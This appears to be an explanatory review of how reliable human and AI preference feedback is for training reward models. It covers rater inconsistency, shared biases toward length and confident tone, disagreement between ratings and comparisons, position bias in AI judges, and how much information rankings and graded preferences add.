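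PluriHarms has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In roughly 106 observations, people scored the prompt that the researchers judged more harmful over 15 points higher than the other. The first analysis counts these gaps as inconsistent, but the researchers' later analysis of the same pairs counts them as consistent.

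The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test of consistency. People scored the two items in a pair within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. These larger gaps occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but in 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave the first reactor request a 100 and the second a 0.

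Even here, the wording may have made a real difference. Annotators gave one reactor request an average score of 79.6 and the other 64.7, so as a group they thought the first sounded worse. That gap is a problem for a developer who wants both requests to get the same score, but it doesn't mean people were changing their minds at random.

Random error alone can also easily push two ratings past the 15-point cut-off. In the well-being survey by Benjamin and colleagues, a typical person's answers on a 0–100 slider had a random error of about 18 points. With that much error, two ratings of the same thing would differ by at least 15 points about 56% of the time. Such ratings can still reflect a stable opinion, and averaging several of them would recover it.

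### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people give some inconsistent answers because they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many apparently had no view and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and averaging them wouldn't reveal an opinion that people don't have.

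A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people react differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference partly reflects what the person cares about, but the answer may change with the wording of the question or the day it is asked.

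The researchers looked for both in PRISM by narrowing the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, then reading and classifying each case. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
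| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the answer | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. Each of the 44 was selected because its scores differed by at least 15 points, so the average difference of 35 points doesn't describe repeated ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

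The classification also relies heavily on judgement. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes because the researchers couldn't think of a plausible preference about them. But the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have consistently thought it was acceptable without knowing what score to give an acceptable greeting. PRISM participants also often rated several models' answers side by side, so the same greeting might reasonably have scored higher in a conversation where the other answers were worse.

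If people rate inconsistently because they have trouble choosing a number, comparisons might avoid the problem. The same person might reliably prefer the greeting to an answer that merely repeats the prompt, but choose at random between two polite greetings. The rating study included no comparisons, so it doesn't show that ratings are less reliable than comparisons. The memory study repeated comparisons but not ratings. A fair test would have the same people rate and compare the same answers, then do both again later.

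### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. Both effects are probably smaller than claimed.

The 13-point gap is between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated majority verdicts from panels of five people. Panels drawn from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half differed on another 11 prompts. Together, these would be 18.7% of the prompts, which may be the source of the headline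 figure.

"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random set

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within the theme as they do in general. The measure doesn't use repeated items, and it can penalise careful judgement. For example, someone who gives a mild privacy question a 10 and a serious privacy violation a 90 has high variance within that theme, while someone who ignores the differences and gives every privacy question a 60 has none.

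Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with lower ratios gave higher average harm scores (correlation −0.65). They interpret this to mean that unstable judges are too permissive. It could also mean that some people treat whole themes as harmful while others distinguish between mild and severe cases. A developer who removed the people who make that distinction would get stricter ratings, but not necessarily better ones. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering people this way would produce a better reward model.

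### Agreeing and being wrong together

Asking more people reduces error only if their mistakes are independent. If each person has a 20% chance of picking the wrong answer, the majority of five people will be right 94% of the time. But if one answer contains a persuasive mistake that each person has an 80% chance of falling for, the majority will be wrong 94% of the time, even though any two people will agree 68% of the time in both cases.

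Length influences many people's choices in the same direction. In the memory study, longer answers and answers with more headings were both more likely to win. In the study's statistical model, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the difference in headings multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.9, and a typical increase in relative length multiplied them by about 1.8. The equivalent figure for how relevant the user's memories were to the question was only about 1.5. The model could predict the choices of people whose data wasn't used to fit it, so these preferences were at least partly shared.

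Headings and detail can make an answer more useful, so preferring them is an error only when that preference outweighs something more important. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by giving judges answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

A confident tone can also make an answer seem more accurate than it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertively language models wrote and found that assertiveness distorted people's perception of how many factual errors the answers contained.

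Presentation order can raise or lower measured agreement, depending on how a study is set up. Suppose people can't tell two answers apart and choose the one on the left 70% of the time. Two people will agree 58% of the time if they see the answers in the same order, but only 42% of the time if one of them sees the order reversed. SAGE used reversed orders, so any shared preference for the first answer would have lowered its agreement figures. In a repeat test that keeps the order the same, a habit of choosing the left-hand answer would look like reliability.

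The order in which answers appear clearly affects some language models that act as judges. Feng and colleagues found that reversing the order led to inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for one model and 76% for another. They didn't measure the effect separately for people.

### When the human feedback comes from an AI

All these figures depend on annotators making their own judgements. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September report for the news site 404 Media, found that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another shared what they presented as a termination letter and said they had used AI because they "needed a little boost".

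A few anonymous interviews cannot show how common it is for contractors to use AI to complete their tasks. But the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and the internal instructions that Cox obtained treat it as a serious concern. They forbid reviewers to use AI detection tools, which they call unreliable, and tell them instead to judge the overall pattern of signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it prohibits the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

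Annotators who use AI could make the data look more reliable. If two people paste the same pair of answers into the same model, they will often get the same verdict, which raises recorded agreement, but that verdict may not match what people want. In the memory study, a language model judge chose the personalised answer in 67% of the pairs where users had a clear preference, while the users chose it in 45%. If annotators relied on that model, high agreement between them would partly reflect the model's tendency to choose personalised answers.

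Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices lower a rater's agreement with themselves and with other raters, so showing the same pair twice can expose them. Someone who always picks the worse answer can pass that test, and a developer would notice only by comparing their choices with other people's.

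## Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree?

If one group of people gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 4, while another group sees the two together and picks B, a reward model trained on the ratings would learn the opposite preference from one trained on the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues ran the early study that raised this problem for language models, and found that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. In most of those cases, one form of feedback produced a tie and the other didn't. Ratings and comparisons favored opposite answers in only 14% of the pairs that people judged.

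### Five hundred pairs, judged both ways

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. The researchers collected both forms of feedback on 500 pairs of answers through Mechanical Turk. Four workers scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and four workers compared each pair and could call the two answers equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, also scored and compared the answers in about 42,000 pairs.

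To compare the forms, Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into choices and counted equal scores as ties. They pooled three workers' judgements for each verdict.

According to an appendix, 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 different workers made the comparisons, so nobody in the human data judged a pair both ways. The headline sounds as if people contradicted themselves, but a mismatch may only mean that the two groups disagreed.

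| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of answer pairs. For another 45%, only one method produced a tie, and for 14.2%, the two methods favored opposite answers. When neither method produced a tie, they favored the same answer 66% of the time.

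That is still weak agreement. Two groups guessing at random, with the same rates of ties, would match on 33% of pairs, so the observed 40.6% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.11. For the pairs where neither form of feedback produced a tie, kappa is about 0.32.

But agreement within a single form of feedback was weak too. One worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half a match. Scored the same way, ratings matched comparisons about as often, at 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%). Pooling three judgements on each side removes some noise, so ratings and comparisons perhaps should have matched more often than this, and there may also be a real difference between the two forms.

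### Ties and close pairs

Ratings produce more ties when people use only part of the scale. About 80% of the answers scored above 4 on the seven-point scale. If scores of 5, 6 and 7 were equally likely, two unrelated answers would tie a third of the time, compared with a seventh of the time if all seven scores were equally likely.

Rounding adds more ties. In the examples Bansal and colleagues published, the pooled rating is the average of three scores, rounded to a whole number. An answer scored 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one scored 4, 5 and 5, because both averages round to 5.

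People who compared the answers had to choose a tie deliberately, using a button marked "use sparingly". They chose ties on 30.9% of pairs, while the ratings were tied on 40.8%. Even if the two groups agreed as closely as possible, this difference would cause mismatches on about 10% of pairs.

Most of the remaining conflict probably comes from pairs that are close in quality. In the earlier example, where A is truly 1 point better than B, ratings put A ahead 68% of the time and comparisons 76%. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is:

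0.68 × 0.76 + 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.59

So ratings and comparisons would pick the same winner only 59% of the time, even though they measure the same quality. If A were 3 points better, they would agree 91% of the time.

The human data fit this pattern. The ratings of the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average when ratings and comparisons favored the same answer, and by 1.28 points when they favored opposite answers. One of the published conflicts involved two nearly identical answers. Raters gave the first 6, 7 and 5 and the second 7, 6 and 7, for rounded averages of 6 and 7. The people comparing them preferred the first by two votes to one. The conflict would have disappeared if one of those votes had gone the other way, or if one of the second answer's 7s had been a 6.

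Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two answers are close, people fall back on particular qualities, such as accuracy or coherence. That may be true, but noise alone would also concentrate the conflicts in close pairs. The researchers needed a second group of raters to separate the two explanations. If two groups of raters contradicted each other as often as raters contradicted comparers, the switch from ratings to comparisons would not explain the conflicts. The researchers did repeat the analysis with different sets of three workers, and the result changed by only 1.6 points, but they drew each set from the same four workers, so any two sets shared at least two people.

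### Three explanations from psychology

The way people express a preference can change the preference. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

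This is called a preference reversal, and the evidence for it is much stronger than anything in the Alpaca data. The same people gave both responses, so differences in taste between people can't explain the result. The reversals also ran mostly in one direction, whereas random error would produce them in both. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. That explanation is hard to apply directly to AI answers because a score from 1 to 7 isn't in the same units as any feature of an answer.

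Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose. In one of their problems, one road-safety programme would lead to 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and another would lead to 570 casualties and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of them gave a number that implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties. People have to work out a trade-off to fill in a number, but they can make a choice for one good reason. Rating an answer also requires giving a quantity, although it isn't the same task as filling in a missing number.

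A third explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. For a 1996 paper, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary would pay more for the intact one ($24 against $20), while people who saw both would pay more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Everyone named a price, so the reversal came from whether people saw the dictionaries together or separately, not from the kind of response they gave.

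Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their judgements, and the explanations fit Hsee's account best. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed several strict rules, and neither answer did. Raters gave the answers 4 and 2, and listed the rules the second one broke. Two of the three people who compared the answers still chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Another task was to use a supplied text to say what the *Age of Empires* games are. All three people who compared the answers chose the more informative one, but raters scored it slightly lower than the other, and one complained that it simply copied the input.

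A rater can recognise a broken rule or copied text as a defect without seeing another answer, but the amount of detail is harder to judge without a comparison. Bansal and colleagues noticed that people who compared answers tended to write about the differences between them, while raters wrote about why each answer was good or bad.

The attribute-weighting theory fits less well. If following the instruction was the most important attribute in the fill-in-the-blank case, the raters gave it more weight than the comparers did. Being interesting may have mattered more to the comparers, but inferring that from their choice would make the theory impossible to disprove. The pattern described in the paper's abstract would fit the theory better, with people rewarding dense answers when rating and accurate ones when comparing. In both of these examples, though, the comparers favoured the denser answer.

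These are a few selected cases with three people on each side, so they can suggest an explanation but not establish one. A further test in the appendix comes closer to Hsee's design. Annotators saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The choices implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Both conditions used the same response scale, so the use of numbers can't have caused the mismatch. Seeing the answers together may have caused it, but so may ties and noise. Again, there was no second set of separate ratings to show how much of the mismatch came from ties and noise.

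### When the same people use both forms

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and comparisons from the same annotators. For each prompt, three to five people read two answers, scored each for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference.

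This agreement is far closer than in the Alpaca data, and it shows that people can rate and compare answers consistently. But the annotators saw both answers during both tasks and had just written down their scores, so they could easily make their choice match them. Wang and colleagues also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarded pairs where even those differed widely, and both steps would raise the correlation.

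Even here, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores had an overall preference for one answer. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings do. Some of these preferences are probably due to chance, since annotators had to choose a side unless they thought neither answer was valid. Three people choosing at random would all pick the same side a quarter of the time, and keeping the three most similar judgements out of four or five makes agreement even more likely.

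Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, separated the two tasks. They recruited 15 experts on Chinese painting and gave each of them 50 paintings to score from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After a two-day break, the experts compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. (Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe the Alpaca study as having used the same annotators for both forms, but their own study really did.)

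They then turned the experts' ratings into choices and measured how well the experts agreed with one another. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.31 for the choices implied by ratings and 0.37 for direct comparisons. The Alpaca study lacked this kind of baseline. Experts who all used ratings still implied different winners for many pairs, so we would expect a fair amount of mismatch between ratings and comparisons even if the form of feedback made no difference.

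The comparisons agreed somewhat better, but the experts spent about 108 hours on them and only 7 on the ratings. Zhao and colleagues also used two methods to merge the ratings and comparisons into a single score, and the two methods ordered 98.5% of pairs the same way. That doesn't show that ratings and comparisons agree with each other, because both methods used the same data.

### AI judges

A language model can both rate and compare the same answers without getting tired, so researchers have much more data on AI judges than on people. But AI judges' inconsistencies may have different causes from people's, so this data can't replace the missing human experiments.

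In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons matched on 42% of pairs. About 49% of pairs were tied in only one of the two forms, and on 9% the two forms favored opposite answers. Where both forms picked a winner, they agreed 62% of the time. These figures are similar to the human ones, but the ties in the comparisons arose differently. The model had to pick a winner for each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order, which happened on 47% of pairs. These ties show that the model was sensitive to position, not that it judged the answers equal, though Bansal and colleagues call this hedging. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

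Feng and colleagues ran a larger test on the easy and hard pairs from SAGE. Thirteen models, the newest from 2025, scored every answer twice, and the researchers averaged each model's two scores. They counted a match when the answer with the higher average also won that model's own pairwise comparison.

| Model | Match on easy pairs | Match on hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Chat (highest on both) | 78% | 42% |
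| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (lowest on hard pairs) | 53% | 20% |
| Claude-3-Haiku (lowest on easy pairs) | 46% | 38% |

For all thirteen models, ratings and comparisons agreed on fewer than half of the hard pairs, where the answers are similar in quality. Random choices would agree half the time if there were no ties, so ties probably explain the lower rate. When two answers have equal average scores, the ratings don't favor either one.

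The 2026 paper *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that an AI judge that could give any score from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores in 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it almost always picked one, although it was allowed to call a tie. If one judge scored and compared answers in these ways, its scores and choices could not agree on much more than a third of pairs, however good its judgement was.

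Feng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to models' poorly calibrated internal scales, and say that a comparison gives the model a firmer reference point. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the detail lost in whole-number scores, and replaces them with scores based on the probabilities that the model gives to each possible score. A model that splits its probability between 4 and 5 can then give one answer a 4.4 and another a 4.6, where rounding would have produced a tie or exaggerated the gap. This reduced the conflicts between scores and comparisons, which supports the idea that coarse scoring causes some of them.

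Coarse scales can't explain all of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a test in which both are expressed in dollars. A model estimates the most that a user would pay for an item, and separately estimates how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to like two offers equally. The models' judgements were still inconsistent.

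When an AI judge's scores and comparisons conflict, the comparisons are not always right. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave answers features that AI judges tend to like but that don't make an answer better. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences based on absolute scores. Scores may be more stable partly because they are insensitive, since a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will rarely change its judgment. Even so, seeing two answers together can draw a judge's attention to a difference that shouldn't matter.

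How much these conflicts matter depends on the purpose. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs cause most of an AI judge's inconsistency but often matter least for ranking. Putting two almost equally good chatbots in the wrong order is a small mistake. Mistakes on close pairs matter more in training, because the reward model has to choose between many similar answers from the same system.

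### The evaluator's form can change the winner

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the form of feedback affects the final system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, a method called best-of-64. People judged the chosen answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some compared the two answers directly, and others rated each one separately, with the higher-rated answer counting as the winner.

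When people compared the answers, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the reward model trained on comparisons no longer had an advantage over the one trained on ratings.

| How people evaluated the answers | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
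| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing them | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating them | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the reward model trained on that form of feedback, but the human results support only half of this conclusion. With 553 instructions, the margin of error on each win rate is up to about four points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the bottom row is not evidence of a real difference. The 5.9-point lead for comparisons in the top row is stronger evidence, though it could still be partly chance. The two reward models also had unequal budgets, with $600 spent on collecting comparisons and $150 on ratings.

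The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the evaluating. In a version of the experiment with a different reward model, when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers, the ratings-trained system had a win rate of 47.7% against DaVinci-003, and the comparison-trained system had 42.0%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the answers instead, the comparison-trained system led by 47.3% to 43.9%. The pattern remained when the researchers turned the ratings into choices and trained both reward models in the same way, so the training method wasn't the cause. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training feedback, and a reward model that has learned a judge's rating habits should do well when the same judge rates the answers it picks.

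The human result doesn't have this problem, because the human evaluators provided none of the training data. If that result is real, comparing must lead both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo to favour a kind of answer that people favour less when they rate it alone. Either way, a developer who tests a comparison-trained model only with comparisons may overestimate how much it has improved.

### Can one form check the other?

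Researchers often treat pairwise choices as the truth and count a rating as wrong if it implies a different winner. Comparisons have advantages as a standard, since they cancel out an annotator's harshness and can separate answers that a coarse scale would tie. But most chatbot users see one answer at a time. If one answer beats the other only because it includes details that users wouldn't notice were missing, separate ratings may better reflect what users experience. Comparisons may be the better guide for someone deciding which of two chatbots to use.

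Ratings can't be the standard for judging comparisons either. When two answers both get a 6, they may be equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to record the difference, and the scores don't show which.

An outside fact can sometimes show which answer is better. One instruction in the Alpaca study asked for Manchester United's all-time leading goalscorer. The first answer correctly named Wayne Rooney, and the second named someone called Sir Ralph Chapman. Every rater gave the first answer a 7 and the second a 1, and all three comparers chose the first. Ratings and comparisons mostly agree on cases like this, though, and conflict when the answers are close and there is no fact to check.

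Without an outside standard, researchers can still find out whether the two forms measure the same thing, as long as they know how reliable each form is. For the painting experts, the split-half correlation that Zhao and colleagues found was 0.76 for ratings and 0.84 for comparisons. If both forms measure exactly the same quality, the ratings from one half of the experts should correlate with the other half's comparisons at roughly

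√(0.76 × 0.84) = 0.80

A correlation near 0.80 would mean that the forms disagree only because both are noisy, and more judgements would make them agree more closely. If the correlation were 0.50, the experts would be valuing different things when they rate and when they compare. More data wouldn't fix that, so the developer would have to decide whether the system should learn from the ratings or the comparisons.

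## Do rankings, degrees of preference and ties add reliable information?

A plain comparison records only which of two answers a person preferred. Developers can get more from the same reading by asking for a ranking of several answers, a degree of preference such as "slightly better", or a tie when neither is better. The evidence that these responses can carry more information than a plain choice is much stronger than the evidence that people give the extra information reliably.

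### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

A ranking of K answers implies a winner for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI used rankings to collect data faster for InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators saw four to nine answers to each prompt. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. The 33,000 training prompts produced roughly ten times as many pairs.

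Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If an annotator misreads the worst of nine answers and ranks it first, that one mistake makes 8 of the 36 pairs wrong. Pairs are correlated even without such a mistake. If three answers are equally good, A has a 1 in 4 chance of beating both B and C in two separate comparisons, but a 1 in 3 chance of ranking above both in a single ranking.

This caused overfitting when OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. In a single pass, the reward model learned the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the result. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reward model for scientific hypotheses. When the training data included pairs whose result followed from other pairs, the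 model's accuracy was near 90% on the training data but below 60% on the test data.

The usual model of rankings shows how much a ranking is really worth. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), pairs with no answer in common are independent under that model, so a ranking of nine contains at least four independent comparisons. For answers of nearly equal quality, the model implies that a ranking of K answers is worth

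2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

independent comparisons.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent comparisons | Worth per answer read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.4 |

A ranking of nine answers contains only a third as much information as 36 separate comparisons, but still almost three times as much per answer read as a single comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that OpenAI's averaging stops prompts with many answers from dominating the training. Without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. Averaging makes them count the same, although, according to the table, the longer ranking contains about three times as much information.

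Longer rankings also leave less money for other prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated this trade-off for the data used to test reward models, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More answers per prompt made the tests better at predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but the benefit faded quickly when the number of comparisons was small. Adding answers did not significantly improve predictions of reinforcement learning results.

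### Fitting the whole ranking

The direct way to use a ranking is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to three or more items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. For the ranking A, then C, then B,

P(A, C, B) = e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C) × e^s_C / (e^s_B + e^s_C)

If e^s is 4 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B, the probability of the ranking A, C, B is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. Splitting the ranking into three pairs and multiplying their Bradley–Terry probabilities gives 36%. The pairwise version also gives a total probability of 18% to circular results, such as A over C, C over B and B over A, which a ranking can't contain.

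*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) compared the two methods on simulated rankings of four and nine items. Both methods' estimates approached the true scores as the data grew, but fitting the whole ranking gave smaller errors, especially with nine items. However, the simulated data followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, and people may not rank that way.

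It assumes that the odds between A and B don't depend on which other answers the person sees. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), GPT-4 simulated annotators who chose among answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reward model trained on pairs correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher, but one trained on sets of four scored GPT-3.5's higher.

Vote-splitting can cause this kind of failure. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer detailed answers, one third prefer short ones, and they pick only the best answer from a set of three nearly identical detailed answers and one short one. Each detailed answer gets 22% of the votes and the short one gets 33%, so the short one scores highest. A full ranking avoids this because it also records that two thirds of the annotators put the short answer last.

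### Do people rank long lists well?

The estimates in the table assume that people order nine answers as accurately as they order two. *Principled Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2003 recommendation to rank no more than seven options, because people can keep only a limited number in mind. OpenAI's annotators ranked up to nine answers, but they had already examined and scored each one. People who rank nine answers after one quick reading may not match their 72.6% agreement.

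The middle of a ranking is the hardest part even for careful people. If the quality of nine answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best answer is ahead of the second by 0.55 on average, while the fifth is ahead of the sixth by only 0.27. If the noise in each impression also has a standard deviation of 1, a person would order pairs with those gaps correctly about 65% and 58% of the time. Someone who gets bored and fills in the middle at random therefore loses less information than it seems. But the data don't show which positions the person ranked carefully, so training treats the guesses like any other preference. Best–worst scaling avoids this problem because people pick only the best and worst answers.

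Some evidence suggests that a choice among four isn't much less reliable than a choice between two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Their kappa of 0.47 is almost the same as the 0.46 for OpenAI's later comparisons of two summaries. However, the researchers agreed with paid annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, for kappas of 0.17 and 0.28.

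The results for complete rankings are less encouraging. In Walland and Benton's study, three rankings per essay should have been worth about eight comparisons, but they predicted how well students did on their other essays less accurately than six comparisons did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that examiners were less accurate when ranking essays than when comparing them.

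Rankings also hide inconsistency. Someone who compares three answers in separate pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called an intransitive preference. In a ranking, the same person has to put the answers in a single order, so the three resulting pairs look consistent.

Errors can produce a circle even when someone has a stable order. If three answers are 1 point apart and each impression has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, a person will order each neighbouring pair correctly 76% of the time and the outer pair 92% of the time. Error alone will make about 10% of such triples circular, compared with 25% for someone who guesses. Repeating the comparisons can help distinguish error from an unstable order, because errors rarely produce the same circle repeatedly, while someone who judges one pair on accuracy and the next on humour may well do so.

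### Comparing whole groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a less laborious way to get many pairs from one judgement. The software arranges video clips of a simulated robot into clusters of similar movements. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. Groups of five and three clips could give 15 pairs, but the software samples only five. When the researchers used every pair, training often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

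The main result comes from simulated users on six tasks. Robots trained with the interactive method had reported returns, or total rewards, 69.34% higher than those trained with pairwise comparisons. That figure appears to be a difference of 0.69 on a normalised scale, not a percentage increase, because it is exactly the sum of two other reported differences. A simpler groupwise method scored 41.3% above pairwise comparison, and the interactive method scored 28.04% above the simpler one.

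The interactive users also provided 690 preferences on average, compared with 400 for pairwise users. When the number of preferences was equal, the interactive method's advantage wasn't statistically significant, and the simpler groupwise method did significantly worse than pairs. The simulation also favored the interactive method because the simulated users chose groups using the clips' true rewards, which real people would have to judge by eye.

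Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then used both tools to teach a simulated robot to hop, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs. Robots trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with pairs, and did better in seven of the ten cases. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that this difference is statistically significant, because the sample was so small.

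These results are promising for videos, but the extra preferences are pairs taken from group judgements, so, like pairs taken from rankings, they aren't independent. Participants also found the group tool harder to use. People can spot a falling robot in seconds, but to compare two groups of text they would have to read every answer. The researchers doubt that their design would scale to a language model's huge range of behaviour.

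### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A developer can ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is, instead of giving them more answers to compare. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3, for example, chose among four levels of preference (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*).

One way to train on such choices is to use soft labels. An ordinary label says that A won, which is a 1. A soft label might turn "slightly better" into 0.6 and "much better" into 0.9. If the label is z, the reward model minimises

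loss = −[z × log P(A over B) + (1 − z) × log P(B over A)]

With a label of 0.6, the model learns to score A 0.41 higher than B, and with a label of 0.9, it learns to score A 2.2 higher. A label of 1 has no finite target gap, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Another way is to use a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B − m)) )

With a margin of 1, A's score has to be one point further ahead to give the same loss. With both methods, the developer has to choose a number for "much better".

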